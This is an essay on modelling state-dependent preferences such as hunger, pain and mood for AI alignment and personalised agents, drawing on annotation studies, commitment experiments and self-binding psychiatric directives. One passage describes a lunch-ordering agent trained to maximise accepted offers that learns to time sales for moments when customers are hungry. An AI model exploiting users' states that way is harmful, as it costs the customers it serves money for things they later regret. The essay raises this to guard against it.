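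### Can agreement statistics reveal a state?

*It's Up to Interpretation*, a 2026 workshop paper on text annotation at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that alignment research should model preferences separately for each of a person's internal states, rather than once per person. In its studies, different emotional states led to different preferences, but combining the answers hid these differences. Standard measures of agreement between annotators couldn't distinguish them from random noise.

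For example, suppose annotators, human or not, always prefer reply A when anxious and reply B when calm, and half of them are anxious. Two randomly chosen annotators agree half the time, as they would if they all chose at random. If the data include each annotator's state, the pattern is obvious, because annotators in the same state always agree.

The annotators in the studies were language models, so the results don't show how much real people's preferences change with their emotions, or in which direction. A model that plays an anxious reader draws on what it has learned about how anxious people write and respond, which may include stereotypes. The role-play may also be shallow. Harry and colleagues found that three language models, including GPT-4o, changed their answers when given a user's psychological profile but barely distinguished between profiles. Newer models may do better. Simulated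 annotators can still help researchers choose which questions to put to people in different states.

A hidden variable that improves predictions of human annotators' judgments may not be an emotion. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed people's stated preferences by altering the question or training them to judge in a particular way, while keeping the underlying reward the same. A model could misclassify such a change as a shift in mood. Replacing the least consistent annotators would not remove the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't predict inconsistency from annotators' demographics or psychological traits, and found that it depended on the combination of person and topic. This suggests recording the circumstances of each answer as well as who gave it.

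### Ways to measure the state

| Measure | Captures well | Main source of error | May reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report in the moment | Feelings the person notices | Interrupts the activity | What the person chooses to report |
| Self-report afterwards | The course of a whole episode | Memory and the person's present state | The same |
| Time since eating or sleeping | Ordinary hunger and tiredness | Unrecorded snacks, illness and differences between people | Daily routine, fasting or insomnia |
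| Sensors | Bodily arousal and some aspects of sleep | One reading can have several causes | Continuous information about health |
| Text | Feelings the person expresses | Topic and style mistaken for state | Moods the person didn't mean to disclose |

Self-report is the most direct way to record a person's state, but it takes effort. Labelling emotions from a recording afterwards can take as long as the original activity. To reduce this work, *PREFAB* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses video game logs to predict where a player's excitement changed sharply, has the player label only those parts, and fills in the rest. In a study of 25 people, it reduced mental effort and increased confidence without making the labels worse.

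PREFAB's prediction model learns by comparing moments, because people find it easier to judge which of two moments was more exciting than to rate either with a number. A lunch agent could ask whether the customer is hungrier than at this time yesterday. But the answer wouldn't show how hungry the customer is, since someone less hungry than yesterday may still be ravenous.

Time since eating takes no effort to record and doesn't depend on the customer's answers, so it's useful for checking a state inferred from choices. If the agent infers that a customer is hungry because they picked a burger, it can't use that inference as evidence that hunger makes them pick burgers. A record of when they last ate would be an independent test, provided it included food from elsewhere.

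Text is easy to collect, but other people may misread the writer's emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares other people's readings of a text with the emotions its writer reported, and warns that models trained on mistaken readings will learn the mistakes. A language model that infers hunger or distress from a customer's message could make the same kind of mistake.

Harry and colleagues estimated how much people's psychological profiles vary with context. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they took three posts, each from a different community, and had GPT-4o rate every post on 26 traits, values and attitudes. They attribute about 74% of the variation to changes within a person and 26% to stable differences between people.

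Those figures are weak evidence about states. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that chance variation in people's averages inflates the 26%. If their calculation doesn't correct for this, pure noise would give almost the same figure. With three posts per person, the variance of people's averages would be a third of the variance of single posts, and (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) is 25%. Their two ways of extracting features from a post also hardly agreed on individual traits, with an average correlation of 0.06. Ratings of anxiety and related traits were higher in communities about suicide and depression, so the posts did contain some information about context. But communities differ in topic and audience as well as in how their members feel.

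### Privacy and the exploitation of hot states

A record of hunger, sleep and stress can reveal illness, religious fasting or a relapse into addiction. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL so that each client in a network estimates its own z from local data. In a lunch service, each customer's phone could be a client, so the company wouldn't need to collect everyone's answers in one place. The phone would still hold a description of the customer's state, and the orders placed through it could reveal part of that description. Keeping only a coarse label such as "hungry" and deleting the sensor readings would reduce what a leak could expose.

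Local storage doesn't stop an agent from using the state against the customer. For example, a hungry customer with a projection bias of 1/2 will pay up to $80 for the standing order of 20 burgers that is worth $60. At $70, they will accept and lose $10. An agent that detects hunger and earns a commission can send the offer at 11:45, and DoorDash's agent can already text customers first. An agent trained to maximise accepted offers, with the state as an input, will tend to learn which states make people accept, even if nobody designed it to exploit customers.

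*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a related problem on platforms that recommend content. In its model, a deliberate process determines whether the user engages with a recommendation, and an impulsive one determines for how long. A platform that treats long sessions as evidence of what people want will learn from the impulsive process. The paper analyses how much foresight users need to steer the recommendation algorithm towards their own interests. Users' foresight is a poor safeguard against offers timed for hot states, when users are most likely to overlook what they will want later.

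The same information can protect the customer. The customer's agent could detect that they are hungry and delay the offer until after lunch, or show what the burgers would be worth to them over a typical month. An auditor could test how a company uses the customer's state by sending the same offer at random times and comparing how many customers later cancel. A higher cancellation rate for offers sent before lunch would suggest that hunger was leading people to buy things they didn't want. Companies could also let an agent use the customer's state to choose today's meal but not to time sales messages.

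### Why better predictions are not enough

A model can correctly predict a person's mistaken forecasts without learning what the person will actually want. In Schilbach's example, a customer who is full offers $2 for a burger that will be worth $5 to them in the evening. An agent that learns from many such offers, and records that the customer was full, will correctly predict the next offer but still undervalue the burger by $3.

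To correct the forecast, a model needs to know the person's state when the outcome arrives as well as their state when they answer. If the customer choosing between A and B has a projection bias of 1/4 and is hungry now but will be full when the meal arrives, the best prediction is that they are equally likely to choose either. An agent that also has answers the customer gave while full, about meals they would eat while full, can order B. But its designers still have to assume that those answers are the ones to trust, and predictive accuracy can't test that assumption.

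Better predictions also don't settle how much each state should count in a standing order. *HorizonBench* avoids this question by giving each preference a single current value, which makes sense when a life event has changed the preference. But someone who is hungry at noon and full at two has a different current preference each time. If the agent treats the preference at sign-up as the current one, the whole standing order depends on whether the customer was hungry when signing up.

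## Rules that one state makes for another: commitment studies, surveys and law

A customer who signs up for a daily burger while hungry has also made a rule for the times when they are full. The agent will apply that rule at every lunch, although nobody asked the customer to agree to it while full. The fourth approach is to ask the person in each state which rules they would accept for the other state, and to keep only the rules they endorse in both.

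### Two selves who never meet

In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) recalls seeing a film about an Antarctic expedition as a boy and deciding to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He was warm when he made that decision. In the night he would wake up too cold to fetch the blanket and resolve to put it back the next day, but by bedtime he was warm again and would always leave it off. Schelling suspected that people forget how unpleasant such regimes are, since it is "easy to be brave when the danger is remote".

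Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, separates this kind of conflict from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who expects to want a late film usually books a hotel room with a television, but another may ask for a room without one, or even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Hunger is mostly like the first case. A full customer is normally happy for their hungry self to enjoy dinner, so the agent needs a good forecast but no binding rule. Rules are for cases like the second, where a person in one state objects to what they will do in another.

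A person in one state can't bargain with the same person in another state, as two people in conflict can, because the two states are never present together. In a footnote, Schelling imagines each self hiring an attorney so that the attorneys could reach and enforce a bargain. An assistant that talks to the person in both states could carry proposals from one state to the other.

### The procedure, with a worked case

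Suppose a woman with recurring back pain uses an assistant that can buy things for her and keeps her instructions for doctors. When pain keeps her awake she shops online for distraction, and when she is calm she regrets much of what she bought. When calm, she also dislikes the idea of strong painkillers and is inclined to tell her doctors never to give her any. When she is in pain, that instruction appals her. The assistant could proceed as follows:

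1. While she is calm, ask which rules she wants for nights of pain, and which limits she would accept on her calm decisions.
2. On a night of pain, ask which rules she wants for her calm self, and which limits she would accept on future nights like this one.
3. Put each proposal to her in the other state, and narrow it until she accepts it there or drops it.
4. For each rule that survives, write down what triggers it, what it can do, when it expires and who judges that the trigger has occurred.
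5. After each use, ask her in both states whether to keep it.

People in a hot state often accept more restraint for next time than for now, as the hungry office workers did in the Amsterdam snack experiment. She may therefore still need a rule that she accepts while in pain. The assistant should ask her about future nights, not about tonight's purchase.

Suppose that when calm, she first proposes blocking all purchases after 11 p.m. When in pain, she rejects this because she might need a taxi to hospital, but she accepts a delay on expensive orders. Suppose also that when in pain, she first demands that doctors give her whatever she asks for in that state. When calm, she refuses because she might ask for an unsafe dose, but she agrees not to rule out pain relief altogether.

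| | Spending rule | Pain-relief rule |
|---|---|---|
| State it binds | In pain | Calm |
| Trigger | An order over $50 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. | She is in pain and asks for relief |
| Effect | The assistant holds the order until 9 a.m., then asks again | Any earlier refusal of pain relief lapses |
| Limits | Medicine and transport are exempt | A doctor must consider the treatment safe |
| Expiry | Three months, unless she renews it in both states | One year, unless she renews it in both states |
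| Who judges the trigger | The assistant, from the clock and the price | She does |

The spending rule uses the time of day as a proxy for pain, so it will sometimes delay an order that she places calmly at midnight by a few hours. Delays are easy to agree on because they do little harm if the purchase was sensible and can prevent a good deal of harm if it wasn't.

She may dislike each rule in the state that it binds and still accept the two together. Suppose she scores the spending rule at +6 when calm and −2 in pain, and the pain-relief rule at −1 when calm and +8 in pain. Together the rules score +5 when calm and +6 in pain, so in either state she gains from accepting both. Scores are added only within a state, so nobody has to decide whether a point is worth the same in both, as the designers of a weighted sum must. But cancelling a rule must then also require her agreement in both states.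 Otherwise she could keep the rule she likes and drop the other.

### Self-binding directives

Psychiatry has the most developed rules of this kind. In a self-binding directive, a person with an episodic mental illness agrees, while well, to compulsory treatment in a future crisis and tells clinicians to overrule their refusal then. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. It suits conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which a person may refuse treatment during an episode and later wish they had received it.

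The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes its requirements. The person must pass an assessment of decision-making capacity when writing the directive. The directive must state the circumstances that activate it, the care requested, how long compulsory treatment may last, how long the directive remains valid and whom to contact. Before treatment begins, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. Under the original rules, published in the official gazette Staatsblad (2006), a directive lasted one year and the person could renew it.

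A person has to meet the same conditions to cancel or change a Dutch directive as to write one, so someone entering an episode can't simply cancel it. Germany requires no formalities for cancelling an advance directive. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because Germans can use directives to refuse treatment even at great risk to themselves, and someone who cancels a refusal is accepting care. If the woman with back pain lived in Germany, she could refuse painkillers in advance and cancel the refusal once she was in pain, and her pain-relief rule would have the same effect.

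van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch people who had directives, thirteen professionals who had worked with them and one policy expert. Many valued the chance to start treatment early, before the person became dangerous enough to meet the usual legal threshold. Some said that having a directive could make compulsion unnecessary, because it reminded people of what they had wanted and persuaded them to accept treatment voluntarily.

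The trigger caused more difficulty. One woman's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to tell where that ended and hypomania, a milder form of mania, began. Another participant's sister warned the clinic that things were going badly, but staff had seen the participant the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within weeks, the sister was clearly right. An assistant could use a more measurable trigger, such as three nights with under four hours' sleep, but parents of newborns could also meet it. A sensible compromise is for the measurement to start a review and for people named in the directive to make the decision.

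Delay can also make a directive ineffective. In one case, a patient had used a directive to ask for immediate medication, but the hospital ward learned of it only a week after admission. In another, everyone, including the court, agreed that authorisation was urgent and should take three days, but it took longer. Van Melle and colleagues support a procedure in which the psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

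Few Dutch patients have completed a directive, and the people interviewed had chosen to use or support one, so their approval is weak evidence of how most patients would feel. The interviewees worried more about slow courts and vague criteria for when a directive takes effect than about the principle of binding oneself.

### What people with bipolar disorder would accept

A much larger group answered a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a response rate of only 5.61%, counting carers. The sample included 932 people who said that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder.

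The survey asked people whether it was a good idea to state in advance that their care plan should still apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no. The question opened with the statement that some people think this is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement, and it didn't mention compulsory treatment.

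Among the 565 who also gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% against. Support was higher in this group, probably because neutral respondents were less likely to give usable reasons, not because thinking about reasons increased support. Only 31% of neutral respondents gave usable reasons, compared with 64% of supporters and 72% of opponents.

Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite change, after which they could not make sound decisions about treatment. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. One supporter already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary and felt this gave them back power.

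Half of the 65 opponents raised practical problems, for example that the plan might be out of date. Forty per cent said their thinking during an episode was still valid, and the same share feared for their rights or dignity. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state and found depression far more destructive, but expected a psychiatrist to push for a plan covering both states. A directive limited to depression would meet that objection if the psychiatrist agreed to write it.

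An earlier paper on the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that 88% of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance but 64% had not done so. Low use of directives is therefore weak evidence that people don't want them.

### Paying to restrict oneself

People can say yes in a survey without giving anything up, so economists look for stronger evidence in commitment contracts, in which people give up money or freedom now to make a later choice harder or more expensive. Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* includes ordering lunch in advance among its examples of committing oneself.

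Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who visited an office daily for three weeks and took a breath test. Some received payments that depended on arriving sober, some received similar payments whether or not they were sober, and the rest chose between the two. More than half chose the sobriety payments when these could at best equal the unconditional ones. More than a third chose them even when they would lose about 10% of a day's income by arriving sober every day, and more if they did not.

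The payments raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or a third. Total drinking hardly changed, because the men drank later in the day. Even so, men with sobriety payments saved over 50% more at the office than men who received similar sums unconditionally. Schilbach suggests moving important decisions away from drinking times, which would be useful even if people drank as much as before. The woman's spending rule similarly moves the decision to the morning without treating her pain.

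Carrera and co-authors warned in 2022 that demand for a commitment can reflect noise or social pressure as well as a wish to be bound. A man who picked at random between Schilbach's two schemes would choose the sobriety payments half the time, so a take-up of a third doesn't prove much by itself. But take-up fell as the cost rose, which means many of the men were considering the money. A lunch agent could test for noise and pressure by offering opposite commitments: a fee for swapping a salad for a burger on one day, and a fee for swapping a burger for a salad on another. A customer who accepts both is probably just agreeing with the agent.

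People may also decline a commitment that would have changed their behaviour. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a grocery delivery programme for 389 people in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, without telling them it was an experiment. Customers chose from 20 foods a week ahead. At the door, delivery staff unexpectedly offered to let them swap up to four items. When everyone could swap, 46% did, and their new selections had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories. In later weeks, customers could give up the right to swap before delivery, and 53% did so.

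People who had swapped earlier were less likely to commit (44%) than those who had not (60%). About 20% of the whole group had swapped and later committed, while about 26% had swapped and later declined. Offering the commitment had no detectable effect on the foods people ended up with. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with the greatest self-control problems are the least aware of them. Some people who declined may simply have enjoyed being able to swap.

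Sadoff and colleagues then estimated who would be worse off under three policies, judging first by what people chose in advance and then by what they chose at the door.

| Policy | People affected | Worse off by advance choices | Worse off by choices at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment to everyone | About 20% | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| Make everyone keep their advance order | About 45% | About 15% | About 30% |
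| Bind only people whose consistent choices show that swapping harms them | About 20% | 0.2% | 7% |

For the last policy, they looked at foods that a person had either chosen both times or rejected both times. They used these foods to estimate how much the person valued qualities such as fat content, then used the estimates to judge the swaps. This comes close to mutual endorsement, because it settles a conflict using only choices the person made both times. A food agent could make the same calculation from its records. But it would be inferring consent from purchases, and a customer who accepts the inferred values might still object to having swaps blocked. The agent should therefore use the result to propose a rule and ask the customer whether to adopt it.

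A much-cited 2002 paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch on self-imposed deadlines no longer counts as evidence. *Psychological Science* retracted it on September 2, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Hyndman and Bisin's *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) had failed to reproduce one of its experiments, and Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson's *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) reported signs of tampering in the original data. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to those data, points out that the replication found that people wanted to commit themselves, but not that their deadlines helped.

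### Has the other state agreed?

People consent to most of these rules in only one state. Sadoff and colleagues asked customers to commit before the food was in front of them. Dutch patients must have capacity when they write their directives. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes documents that the 2025 reform of the UK's Mental Health Act introduces. People also write these when they are well. Schilbach's drivers are a partial exception, because some probably chose the special payments after drinking. His figures imply that only about 39% arrived sober without those payments.

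Defenders of directives reply that a person in a severe episode can't judge the question, and most of the supporters in the bipolar survey described themselves that way. This is a good reason not to wait for agreement from someone who is psychotic, but it doesn't apply to everyone in a hot state. Schelling describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs the crew not to cauterise the stump after the whale severs his leg. Ahab knows what will happen to an untreated wound, and he understands the pain of the iron better than the men holding him down. The woman with back pain is in a similar position when she asks for relief.

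When nobody can usefully ask a person at the height of a state, an assistant has partial substitutes. It could ask at the first signs of the state or during a milder episode, or consult someone who has been through the state and will argue for it, much like Schelling's attorney. Some of the Dutch interviewees wanted peer experts, trained staff who have had a mental illness themselves, to help write directives for this reason.

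Rules can also give more power to the person in crisis. At a Swedish hospital, patients can sign a contract that lets them admit themselves for brief stays. *Patient-initiated brief admission* (Hagsäter, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 patients before and after signing and found a marked decrease in inpatient care. There was no comparison group, and people may sign up after an unusually bad period, so some would probably have improved anyway. The contract is still a useful model because a patient in crisis does not have to persuade anyone that the need is real.

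### Agreement that rests on a bad forecast

Even a rule that a person accepts in both states may depend on projection bias. Suppose strong pain relief would be worth 10 points to the woman when she is in pain but is worth only 2 to her now, while she is calm, and she counts its risks as a loss of 7. With an α of 1/2, she predicts that the relief will be worth 6, so she refuses it in advance. If she had predicted its value accurately, she would have accepted it. When in pain, she could make the opposite mistake and agree to a treatment whose side effects will bother her more than she expects once the pain has gone.

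The assistant can reduce the problem by splitting the question. While she is in pain, it asks how much relief is worth to her, and when she is calm, it asks how much the side effects trouble her, so that each answer concerns something she is experiencing or has recently experienced. Giving the rule a short expiry date also helps, because she can reconsider it after living under it once.

In the bipolar survey, people who had already received compulsory treatment were more interested in self-binding, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain the support for directives. Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents had been formally detained, but there were so few opponents that this gap could be due to chance. Interest was also higher among people who trusted mental health services. People harmed by compulsory treatment may have less trust and be less willing to answer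 a charity's survey, so their forecasts could be missing from these figures.

### When the states agree on nothing

In Ahab's case there may be no rule for deciding which of his wishes the crew should follow. Beforehand he might tell them to hold him down whatever he says, but when the iron comes he wants them to let go. Delay would not help, because the wound needs immediate treatment. Schelling tried to decide whether an hour of extreme pain was worth the years of life it would add, and concluded that he couldn't, any more than he could weigh one man's pain against another man's life. He sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but admitted that he was not in pain himself when he made that choice.

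The procedure therefore needs a default for when it produces no rule. If the person can reverse the choice, the assistant can follow the preference they have in their current state. If the choice is irreversible, someone has to choose openly between the preferences of the two states, and the assistant should leave that to the person's doctors, family or a court. Schelling credits the philosopher Jon Elster with another proposal, which is to treat the self that plans ahead as the authentic one. This doesn't settle the case of the woman with back pain, because she plans ahead in both states. When she is in pain, she wants to restrict what she can decide when calm.

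American law, as Schelling described it in 1982, usually gave priority to what a person wanted in their present state over what they had asked for in an earlier one. A person could not authorise a weight-loss clinic to hold them if they later asked to leave, although they could agree that the clinic would be paid only if they stayed. Promises were enforceable when someone else had an interest in them, but a vow to oneself had no legal standing. Schelling thought this left a gap in the law and suggested cautious experiments to fill it.

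He also saw dangers in enforceable vows. A person who has sworn never to smoke may learn that they are dying and no longer have a reason to abstain. The "wrong" self may also act first and bind the other. Requiring agreement in both states is meant to prevent this. Worst, in his view, others may demand vows that are voluntary only in name. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of prison if she agreed to sterilisation. An employer or insurer could similarly ask to see the rules in someone's assistant, or make a discount depend on them. The assistant should keep such rules private and let the person leave an agreement after a fixed delay without having to give a reason.

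### Thanks after the event

People who override someone's wishes often point out that the person later thanked them. Schelling at first thought that Ahab's gratitude would settle his case, then doubted it. A person who gives thanks afterwards is judging from a cold state again, as women are when they look back on labour. Some treatments also change the values people use to judge those treatments. When the choice is between living and dying, only people who were kept alive can say afterwards whether they are glad.

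Schelling offers a way to make the thanks more informative. Suppose Ahab recovers, thanks the crew and then learns that his other leg is infected and needs the same treatment. He may hesitate to say thank you again, in case they take it as permission. An assistant can apply this idea by asking "Should I do this again next time?" instead of "Are you glad I did it?" The woman's answer will then affect what happens to her, and she can give it both on a calm morning and on the next night of pain.

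For small purchases, the assistant could, with her permission, hold a random half of her late orders and let the rest through. A week later, it would ask how satisfied she is with each outcome. If she is as pleased with the orders it let through as with those it held, her approval reflects a habit of accepting whatever happened and does not support the rule. This comparison is impossible for the most serious rules, because doctors could not ethically treat only a random half of the patients whose directives call for treatment.
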